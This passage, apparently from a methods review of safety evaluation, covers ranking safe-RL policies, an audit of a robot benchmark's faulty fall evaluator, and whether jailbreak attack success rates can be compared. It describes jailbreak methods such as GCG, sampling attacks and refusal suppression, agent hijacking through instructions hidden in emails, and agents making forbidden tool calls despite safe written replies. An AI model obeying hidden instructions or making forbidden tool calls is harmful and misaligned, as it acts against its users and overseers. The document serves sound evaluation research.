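| EMCC, if A's unsafe steps are consecutive | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| EMCC, if they fall into ten equal stretches | 0.1 | 0.5 | A |

Each extra measure adds information about the policies, but it also gives A's and B's developers another chance to find one that makes their own policy look better. A weighted score would give a single ranking, but someone has to choose the weights. Even for reward and cost, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that it is generally unclear, and depends on the task, whether a little more cost is acceptable for more reward.

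One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone who cares only about those measures should prefer the dominant policy, however they weight them. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

Such stalemates become more likely as the list of measures grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, consider two options and m independent measures without ties. Each option has a chance of 1/2ᵐ of being better on all of them, so the chance that either dominates is

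2 × 1/2ᵐ = 1/2ᵐ⁻¹.

If the measures were independent, the chance of dominance would be 50% with two measures and about 3% with six. But safety measures are rarely independent. Dominance is more likely when measures tend to agree and less likely when they conflict, as reward and safety often do.

In Safety Gym's results, whether one algorithm dominates another can depend on which environments are averaged. Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian, so neither dominates. On the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with little computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, because its return is higher and its cost rate is lower, though only by 0.001.

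Another kind of dominance, first-order stochastic dominance, compares whole cost distributions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train language models to give less harmful answers. Under this rule, one policy is safer than another if its cost is no higher at any quantile and lower at some. The rule can't rank A and B either, because A's cost is equal to or lower than B's up to the 99th percentile and higher beyond it.

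People who agree that worse outcomes deserve at least as much weight as milder ones can still reach a partial verdict. Chittepu and colleagues describe spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of cost using weights that never fall as the cost rises. The family includes expected cost, which weights every quantile equally, and CVaR, which weights only the worst share. Every measure in the family ranks B as at least as safe as A. A's cost exceeds B's by 99 over the top 1% of episodes, which adds up to 0.99, while B's exceeds A's by 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles, which adds up to only 0.49. The weights on the top 1% are also at least as high as those on the lower percentiles. Violation probability is outside the family because it treats a cost of 100 like a cost of 1. The case for A therefore depends on the view that it matters only whether an episode goes wrong, not how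 badly.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) extends the idea to several measures at once. It also uses the size of differences on measures where that size is meaningful, which can make it possible to rank pairs of classifiers that ordinary dominance cannot.

Dominance doesn't require weights, but the result can depend on which measures researchers choose. A would dominate B if a paper reported only violation probability and VaR at α = 0.1, but B would dominate A if it reported only expected cost and CVaR. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the list of measures before the test and publishing the cost of every step, from which readers can calculate any measure in the table.

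## Can the safety ranking change when the behaviour does not?

Publishing the cost of every step helps little if the software assigns those costs incorrectly. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, November 2026) audited a public safety leaderboard for robot models and found that two versions of its evaluator ranked two models in opposite orders, although both versions scored exactly the same movements.

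*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark behind the leaderboard. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 170 tasks in 11 suites with three levels of difficulty. The five safety suites report a success rate and an average total cost per episode, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model. Some costs build up step by step, for example while the gripper touches an obstacle. Others come from a check at the end of the episode, which adds 10 for each object that counts as fallen.

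### A wrong reference position

Jiang distinguishes the released evaluator, which is in the downloadable package, from the current evaluator, which has been in the project's repository since July 2026. The released evaluator compares an object's position and orientation with a stored reference to decide whether the object has fallen. The reference should describe how the object stood at the start of the episode, but in two suites it often doesn't.

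In the suite with moving obstacles, the simulator first places each object at random and stores that placement as the reference. The test protocol then moves the objects to fixed starting positions without updating the reference. The median difference between a teapot's starting orientation and its reference ranged from 38° to 102°, depending on the teapot. A second mistake, reading a rotation's four numbers in the wrong order, lowered the threshold for a fall from about 29° of rotation to 11°. In the suite with static obstacles, the object files set the reference about 7 cm too high. The evaluator counts a drop of more than 5 cm as a fall, so it records a fall when these objects settle, before the robot has moved.

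The released evaluator also checks for falls only when the robot completes its task, so a robot that runs out of time gets no cost for them. The falsely added cost averages 6.85 per success on the easiest level with moving obstacles, and 10 and 20 on the two harder levels with static obstacles. A model that succeeds more often therefore tends to get a higher cost, however carefully it moves.

### A robot that never moves

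To isolate the fault, Jiang set up the tasks as usual but kept the robot still for 150 steps. Any fall the evaluator reported was suspect, because the robot had not touched the object. The table counts each object in each run as one trial.

| Objects | Trials | "Falls", released evaluator | "Falls", current evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots, moving-obstacle suite | 1,560 | 1,352 (86.7%) | 0 |
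| Mugs, moving-obstacle suite | 1,560 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects in the static-obstacle suite | 1,950 | 1,950 (100%) | 0 |
| Objects in the hazard-avoidance suite | 650 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 5,720 | 3,303 | 0 |

The counts were the same at the start, after 50 steps and after 150, so the evaluator had marked these objects as fallen before a robot could have done anything. It did not mark the mugs as fallen because their stored references happened to match their starting positions.

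The motionless robot is a zero check, like checking that an empty kitchen scale reads zero. The false falls don't cancel out when models are compared, because the evaluator adds them only to successful episodes and models differ in how often they succeed. A constant error would cancel out, just as a scale that always reads 20 g too high still gives the right difference between two weights.

An evaluator that always reported zero falls would pass a zero check. The current evaluator passes partly because it ignores the stored references, which are still wrong. It tests only whether an object has tilted by more than 30°, so a mug that dropped off a table and landed upright would not count as fallen. To measure how many real falls an evaluator misses, it must be calibrated with known falls.

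Zero checks have also found faults in tests of language-model agents. τ-bench has agents handle customer requests and scores them mainly by the final state of a database. Some requests should be refused, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4%, on the released scorer. In the robot benchmark RoboCasa, an object can start on the counter it is supposed to be moved to, so the robot succeeds before it moves. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this case in an audit that found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks. On a task in another of those benchmarks, fixing the bugs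 raised one model's success rate by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first.

### The same runs, scored twice

Jiang then compared the two evaluators on the easiest level with moving obstacles, using 500 episodes of the model π₀ and 600 of the model SmolVLA. The actions and starting states were identical under both evaluators in every episode. π₀ completed its task in 89% of episodes and SmolVLA in 36%.

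| Average cost | π₀, released | SmolVLA, released | π₀, current | SmolVLA, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 6.36 | 3.92 | 1.08 | 15.30 |
| Successful episodes | 7.08 | 10.23 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Failed episodes | 0.34 | 0.37 | 6.96 | 23.71 |

π₀'s cost is 2.44 higher than SmolVLA's under the released evaluator but 14.22 lower under the current one. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the 95% intervals for both gaps are well away from zero and the robots behaved identically in both cases.

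The false falls cause the released ranking. Without the penalty for falls, the gap shrinks to 0.15 in π₀'s favour, and its interval includes zero. π₀ looked more dangerous because it completed its tasks more often. Even under the released evaluator, π₀ had a lower penalty per success than SmolVLA.

Jiang treats neither order as a valid safety ranking. Under the current evaluator, almost all of the gap comes from failed episodes. A robot that fails has more time to touch things, because failed episodes run to the 300-step limit while successful ones end after about 100 steps. The current evaluator also counts falls at the end of failed episodes, which accounts for 19% of the gap. A model could therefore improve its safety score by becoming better at the task without becoming more careful.

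Some evidence still favours π₀. If it had failed as often as SmolVLA, with its own average costs per success and per failure unchanged, its current cost would have been about 4.6 (0.36 × 0.39 + 0.64 × 6.96), still well below SmolVLA's 15.3. This adjustment is rough because π₀ failed only 53 times and the two models failed on different mixes of tasks. The extra contact costs also reflect real events. In 79% of the SmolVLA episodes where only the current evaluator added a cost for contact, an obstacle moved more than 2 cm or tilted by at least 30°. This does not show whether people would call those events unsafe. Jiang had planned to ask human annotators but used two copies of one language model instead, and the main result was inconclusive.

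### What re-scoring can and cannot convert

If two evaluators score the same runs and their scores differ only by a constant or a fixed factor, researchers can convert old results from one evaluator to the other without rescoring the runs.

No such conversion works here, because changing the evaluator lowers π₀'s cost from 6.36 to 1.08 but raises SmolVLA's from 3.92 to 15.30. Averaging successes and failures separately doesn't help much either. The released evaluator gives the two models' failed episodes nearly equal costs, 0.34 and 0.37, while the current one gives 6.96 and 23.71. The revision also changed how the evaluator counts contact between the gripper and obstacles, and the old averages don't contain that information, so converting old scores requires the recorded runs.

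Re-scoring also can't show which evaluator is right. For the released fall check, the test with the motionless robot settled that question. Jiang also used the false charge measured in that test to predict fall costs at the next level of difficulty before running it, multiplying the charge by each model's successes on the teapot tasks. The actual fall costs of three models were 2% to 7% above the predictions. Two teapots can add at most 20 to an episode's fall cost, so the actual costs could not have been more than about 17% above the predictions. The test therefore mainly rules out a false charge much smaller than predicted.

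In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) re-scored recorded runs of language-model agents under different scoring rules. Scores changed by at most about one percentage point on tests with a single short answer or program, and by much more on tests with many steps. On MLE-Bench, where agents enter data-science competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% if a pass meant beating the median entry and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of two leading models of the time.

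Researchers can also use recorded runs to study aspects of safety that the original test did not cover. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls in 4,855 runs where an agent's written reply to a harmful request was safe. In 1,002 of these runs (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call. They could not have found this from the scores for the written replies alone.

### How many published scores are affected

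Jiang looked for traces of the released evaluator in the leaderboard's published figures. One suite tests whether the robot leaves other objects as it found them. On its middle level, a fault in the released evaluator counts one safety rule as broken in every successful episode and never in a failed one, so the average cost is exactly 10 times the success rate. The table that Zhang, Li and colleagues published with the software shows this pattern for all six models. OpenVLA, for instance, has a success rate of 0.66 and a cost of 6.6. This cost contains no information about safety beyond the success rate.

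Of the 30 leaderboard entries that Jiang examined, 26 fit the pattern. Another evaluator could have given the same figures by coincidence, so the fit doesn't prove that the released evaluator produced them. For example, a model that never succeeds and has no cost fits the pattern under any evaluator. The released evaluator could not have produced the four entries that don't fit.

The six-model table gives further evidence. On the easiest level with moving obstacles, multiplying each model's success rate by the average false charge of 6.85 predicts costs of 6.3 for π₀ and 2.2 for SmolVLA, close to the published 6.0 and 2.1. The match is much worse for some other models. UniVLA, for example, has a predicted cost of 1.8 and a published cost of 7.1, so false falls can't account for every figure.

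Jiang estimated the effect on the leaderboard by subtracting a range of possible false charges from each of the 26 entries. Six pairs of models change order at every value in the range, and 93 pairs do so at the single best estimate. Without the original runs, the number of pairs that change order depends heavily on the assumptions about false charges.

The developers had labelled the revision a "non-breaking change", which gives users no reason to think that old and new scores cannot be compared. When Jiang checked, the downloadable package and 14 of 18 public copies of the repository still contained the released fall check.

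### Four defects in a driving and racing pipeline

An evaluator can be correct and still produce misleading scores if other parts of the test are faulty. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) describes four such defects. Tetteh and Fleming built their pipeline on Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and MetaDrive to study whether an image model could help train safer driving policies.

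- **Test scenarios that were training scenarios.** The evaluation divided each MetaDrive scenario number by 10,000 and used the remainder. Scenario 10,007, which was supposed to be new, became scenario 7 from the training set. This probably makes violation rates look too low for use on new roads. It affects all policies in the same way, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the rates themselves.
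- **Different traffic in the same scenario.** MetaDrive drew new traffic at every reset, even when the scenario number stayed the same. Two runs of one policy in one scenario differed at all 1,000 steps. A comparison that pairs policies by scenario number would mistake differences in traffic for differences in driving.
- **Replays that depend on the hardware.** Five replays on the original group of machines reproduced the recorded runs exactly, while seven on other machines all failed to. Re-scoring a replay on the wrong machine means scoring different behaviour.
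- **A training bonus counted as performance.** The logged reward included a bonus from the image model, which made up more than 99% of the total in nine racing runs. This distorts the reward rather than the cost, but it can make an idle policy look both safe and capable.

Tetteh and Fleming had already reported the first two defects in September, in *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*. That paper also gives an extreme example of the fourth defect. One group of racing policies had a logged reward of 31.8, but its reward from the task was only 0.06. None of the racing policies completed the first stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly travelled shorter distances.

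In the same paper, the image model's apparent safety benefit disappeared when researchers changed the test procedure. On MetaDrive's medium setting, under an early procedure, 41% of episodes had a cost above 100 without the image model and 26% did with it. Under the final procedure, which used fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode, the shares were 26% without it and 28% with it. The trained policies and the number of episodes also differed between the two procedures, so the change can't be attributed to the traffic alone.

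### What to record with a safety score

To make a score traceable, researchers must document everything that could have changed it. Jiang recommends a version card for each evaluator and a log of every safety rule in every episode. Masters and colleagues propose a broader record that also states how the researchers turned the runs into a score and what they left out. The table combines these ideas and fills in the record for π₀'s cost of 1.08.

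| Part of the record | Entry for π₀'s cost of 1.08 | Error it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator version | VLA-Arena revision of 5 July 2026, with simulator versions | Comparing scores from two evaluators |
| Cost rules | Contact checked at every step; a tilt of more than 30° checked at the end, after success or failure | Charging only successful robots |
| Seeds and starting states | Five fixed starting states, 10 waiting steps, at most 300 steps, all seeds listed | Giving two models different situations |
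| Hardware | Processor and graphics card models | Replaying a different run by mistake |
| Raw runs | 500 episodes, 447 of them successful, with actions and costs at each step | Losing the information needed for re-scoring |
| Known error rates | No false falls in 1,040 motionless trials; rate of missed falls unknown | Trusting an evaluator that nobody has checked |

Seeds alone do not identify the starting states. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) ran several simulators in parallel and varied when episodes ended. With the same seeds and episode numbers, one set of four episodes began from states 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the other from states 20, 5, 22 and 7. The record should therefore include the state that the simulator loaded.

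Hardware can affect the behaviour as well as the replay. Jiang found that the cost of a third model, OpenVLA-OFT, depends on the type of graphics card. The gap between its cost and SmolVLA's was 6.1 on one type and 9.3 in earlier runs on another.

The raw runs should include those that crashed or that the researchers excluded. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Such failures can make a model look safer than it is. In Jiang's audit, one model's software could not decode about 47% of the model's outputs, and the robot succeeded in none of 2,800 episodes. Because the released evaluator penalises falls only after a success, this broken model would have had a perfect record on falls.

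The motionless-robot test and the replays need no graphics card, so developers could repeat the test automatically whenever they change the evaluator. Storing and sharing complete runs is harder, especially when they contain private or licensed material. For those runs, Masters and colleagues suggest that the public record state what the researchers removed and why.

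## When can attack success rates of language models be compared?

The choice of evaluator also changes the results of safety tests for language models. These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an evaluator judges an attacker to have achieved. Many use jailbreaks, changes to a request or to a model's settings that get the model to comply with something it would normally refuse. Developers compare success rates to show that one model is safer than another, and researchers do so to show that one jailbreak is more effective than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support either kind of claim.

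### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability. Four choices determine which probability it is:

- the goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that the test set represents
- the success criterion, which defines a harmful answer
- the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows and can change
- the rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result

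They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. First, comparing the probabilities that the two rates estimate must make sense for the claim in question. Second, each rate must validly measure its probability. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares survival three years after the standard treatment with survival two years after a new one. Enrolling more patients would not fix that comparison, because the follow-up times would still differ.

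The first condition resembles JCGM's requirement that two results concern quantities of the same kind. The second goes further than the ISO rule for method-defined measurands, which would allow comparing two rates from the same procedure even if the evaluator was often wrong. Such a comparison only supports claims about how often answers were flagged, while most readers want to know how often they were harmful. A comparison on the same test can also fail for other reasons, such as a developer having trained the newer model on the test questions.

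The choice of test requests can undermine a comparison of attack success rates, because answering some of them may not be unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy at the time for only one of the ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The jailbreak study had reported success rates above 0.80 in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence that either model was unsafe.

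### One attempt or 392

A 2023 study introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that keeps the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its words. On one version of Llama 2, the study reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method and 0.31 for GCG, which alters the text of the request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers generated eight answers to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the attack counted as successful if the evaluator judged that answer harmful. For GCG, the researchers generated only one answer per request.

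If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. A method that works once in a hundred attempts would therefore score far above 0.31 if it had 392 attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, using the altered requests it produces before the final one.

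A repeat of the experiment used 49 answers per request at every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2 except when sampling was most random, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness, because more requests went from having practically no chance of success to having a small one.

The average chance of success per attempt is not enough to predict the result of many attempts. In a hypothetical example, every goal has a 0.2 chance of success per attempt against model D, while a fifth of the goals always succeed against model E and the rest never do.

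| Rule for counting a goal as achieved | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| All ten attempts succeed | 0.0000001 | 0.2 |

The models tie under the first rule, E looks safer under the second, and D looks safer under the third. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the third rule to test whether an attack works reliably, so its success rates fall as the number of attempts rises. The second rule suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer.

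A single-attempt rate q therefore converts only into a range for the chance of at least one success in K attempts:

q ≤ rate after K attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

Model E is at the lower limit and model D is at the upper limit. The upper limit assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent. For q = 0.2 and K = 49, the range is 0.2 to 0.99998, which is too wide to be useful.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a real system somewhere between D and E. The tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. On five malicious tasks, the average success rate against a Claude model from 2024 rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded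 within 25 attempts, so some must have had little or no chance. The choice of attack mattered even more. In one test environment, attacks developed specifically for this model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

Attack methods also differ in how much they gain from extra attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that the more successful of two methods after one attempt can be the less successful after many, and proposes a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a small test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal between a method that repeatedly rewrites a request and one that presents it as fiction. Against the small model Vicuna-7B, rewriting achieved 64% of goals with up to 25 answers per goal, and fiction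 achieved 32% with one. When both could use up to five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one.

A jailbreak that uses many attempts should at least do better than sending the plain request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unchanged 50 times, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, the evaluator flagged at least one answer. The large jailbreak study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of its 17 methods on this model and less than 60% for most of the others, with about 50 attempts each, but its baseline sent each unchanged request only once. The two studies used different evaluators, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks'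 apparent advantage could have come from retrying.

### How evaluator errors distort a rate

Suppose that two tests use the same goals and one attempt per goal. Let α be the true success rate. The evaluator's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. A flagged answer is either harmful or harmless, so the expected reported rate R is

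R = P(harmful and flagged) + P(harmless and flagged)

= TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate, 0.5. The evaluator judges 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the expected reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures determine the error rates:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
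| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of correct verdicts | (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.80 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | (0.76 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.46 | (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 |

The second model looks less safe only because the evaluator flags its answers more readily. This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose evaluators often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based evaluator gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an evaluator based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

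An evaluator's error rate can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It had the highest average success rate (96.0%) when the evaluator only looked for refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7%) when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

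Repeated attempts give an evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 50 attempts produce at least one false alarm for 39.5% of goals (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 unchanged requests 100 times. With one attempt per request, the success rate was zero according to all three of their evaluators. With 100 attempts, it was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model used as an evaluator. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to have produced some harmful answers, but fewer than any of the evaluators' rates implied. False alarms may also have raised the 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues found, since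 very random sampling tends to produce incoherent text.

### Correcting for known errors

If the tester knows the evaluator's error rates, solving the equation for α gives the true rate:

α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This calculation recovered policy A's violation probability in the earlier calibration example. It comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the same form for language models. For the two equally safe models, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5.

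In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. For n test answers, m₁ labelled harmful answers and m₀ labelled harmless ones, it is approximately

u² = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

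The first term comes from the test and the other two from the labelling. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² enlarges all three, so an evaluator that barely distinguishes harmful from harmless answers produces a very uncertain result. The table applies the formula to the first model, with 500 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind.

| Figure | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Reported rate, 0.46 | 0.022 |
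| Corrected rate, 0.50, if the error rates were known exactly | 0.037 |
| Corrected rate with error rates estimated from 200 labels | 0.060 |
| The same with unlimited test answers | 0.047 |

Correction removes the bias but almost triples the uncertainty, which more test prompts can't reduce below 0.047. If the tester also corrects the second model's rate, using a separate set of 200 labels, the uncertainty of the difference between the two rates is about 0.084. The true rates would have to differ by roughly 0.17 for the tester to reliably tell the models apart.

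Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever kind of answer, harmful or harmless, contributes more to the uncertainty. For a model that rarely gives harmful answers, that usually means labelling more harmless ones. When the true rate of harmful answers is 0.05, the false positive rate (FPR) term has 361 times the weight of the true positive rate (TPR) term in the formula.

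Measuring an evaluator's error rates on one model and reusing them for another saves on expensive labels but can make the comparison worse. In the example, applying the first model's error rates to the second gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73 instead of 0.5, which widens the false gap between the models from 0.14 to 0.23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is the same for both models before sharing error rates, but warns that passing this check is not sufficient. The models in the example pass it, since the difference is 0.60 for both.

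Fiedler found the same failure in a test of how accurately two models answered biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the evaluator's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33.0 points, and the whole 95% interval had the wrong sign. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the evaluator was too poor, with a TPR − FPR of only 0.09 for the first model's answers. A different correction method, also calibrated separately for each model, gave the right direction but overestimated the advantage at 14.9 points.

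Evaluators of harmful answers can be just as poor. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier identified 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose language models identified between 6% and 65%. The precision of these three models, meaning the share of flagged answers that were harmful, was between 81% and 94%. At that precision, an evaluator that identifies 6% of harmful answers reports only about 6% to 7% of the true success rate. Gao advises papers to publish both precision and the share of harmful answers identified, and to correct the success rate for precision. Correcting for precision alone removes false alarms without adding back missed successes, so it would move this evaluator's result even further from the true rate.

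Checking an evaluator once is not enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the performance of language-model evaluators fell to near chance when the attacks or the models under test changed.

### Eight evaluators on the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming. Sixty-six report an attack success rate, but only five develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Most of the others take a definition from earlier work or leave the decision to the evaluator.

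The researchers then tested eight evaluators from these papers on the same answers. They ran GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with all 520 requests from AdvBench. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers and found 48 successes. The table shows each evaluator's missed successes and false alarms, measured against these labels and totalled across both models.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed successes | False alarms |
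|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
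| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Six evaluators put Llama 2 and Llama 3 within one percentage point of each other, and the human labels also show little difference. But using only the HarmBench classifier could make Llama 3 look more robust, while using only OpenAI Moderation could make Llama 2 look more robust. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's harmless answers, nearly all of them refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation gap remains statistically significant, but the HarmBench gap does not.

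These counts also show what happens when a tester applies the same error rates to different real models. Over both models combined, OpenAI Moderation has a TPR of 13/48 = 0.27 and an FPR of 45/992 = 0.045. Correcting its results with these rates gives a success rate of −4.8% for Llama 2, which is impossible, and 14.0% for Llama 3. The correction widens the gap between the models from 4.2 points to 18.8, while the gap based on human labels is 0.8. The correction fails because the evaluator's FPR differs between the models, at about 2% for Llama 2 and 7% for Llama 3.

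The attack success rate also depends on the threshold for harm. With the same scores from 1 to 5, the rate is 4.6% if every score of 3 or more counts as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 does.

Larger differences are more robust to the choice of evaluator. A second attack, which alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals, had a higher success rate than GCG under all eight evaluators, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator and the model.

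Wan and colleagues do not treat their labels as the truth, because one person assigned them and wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Under that criterion, instructions for a serious crime count as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. Counting every fake news story would produce more successes. The test covers only two attacks on two older open models, using English requests from one dataset. The instructions given to Llama Guard 3 also left out its usual list of hazards. The review covers conference papers found in June 2025 and may have missed industry reports and jailbreak studies that don't use the term "red teaming".

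### Finding failures without measuring a rate

Red teamers could reply that much of this doesn't matter for their work, because they are looking for failures rather than estimating how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof". One harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing whether the attack succeeds in 2% of attempts or 20%. The tester doesn't need a representative set of goals or a fixed number of attempts, and can change tactics at any time.

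Showing that a model can produce a harmful output even once still depends on judging that output correctly. According to Kaur, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure falsely reports a failure. With ε = 0.01, the factor is 100. But if a tester searches through 50 answers with an evaluator that has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, ε is 0.395 and the factor is only about 2.5. Having an expert read the flagged answer can restore most of the lost evidence, and takes far less work than labelling hundreds of answers to correct a success rate.

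The number of failures that red teamers find in a model depends on how long they search, how skilled they are and which attacks they try. A claim that a new model is safer because red teamers found fewer failures in it therefore has to meet the same conditions as a comparison of two attack success rates.

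## Can a test failure rate be turned into expected harm in use?

To estimate how much harm a model's failures would do in use, we need to know not only its attack success rate but also how often people make such requests and how bad each failure is. Multiplying the three gives risk, a possible common scale for safety results:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of failure per use × harm per failure.

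This scale at least makes it possible to rank policies A (unsafe for 100 steps in 1% of episodes) and B (unsafe for one step in 50% of episodes). If both run equally often, B does less harm whenever an episode with 100 unsafe steps is more than 50 times as harmful as an episode with one. The test results don't include that harm ratio, so someone has to supply it.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

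Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, has long used two failure measures and a rule that links them. Under its main international standard, IEC 61508, engineers rate an emergency shutdown system by the average probability that it fails when needed, because it may sit idle for years. They rate a railway signalling function, which is in constant use, by how often it fails dangerously per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the bands:

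| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
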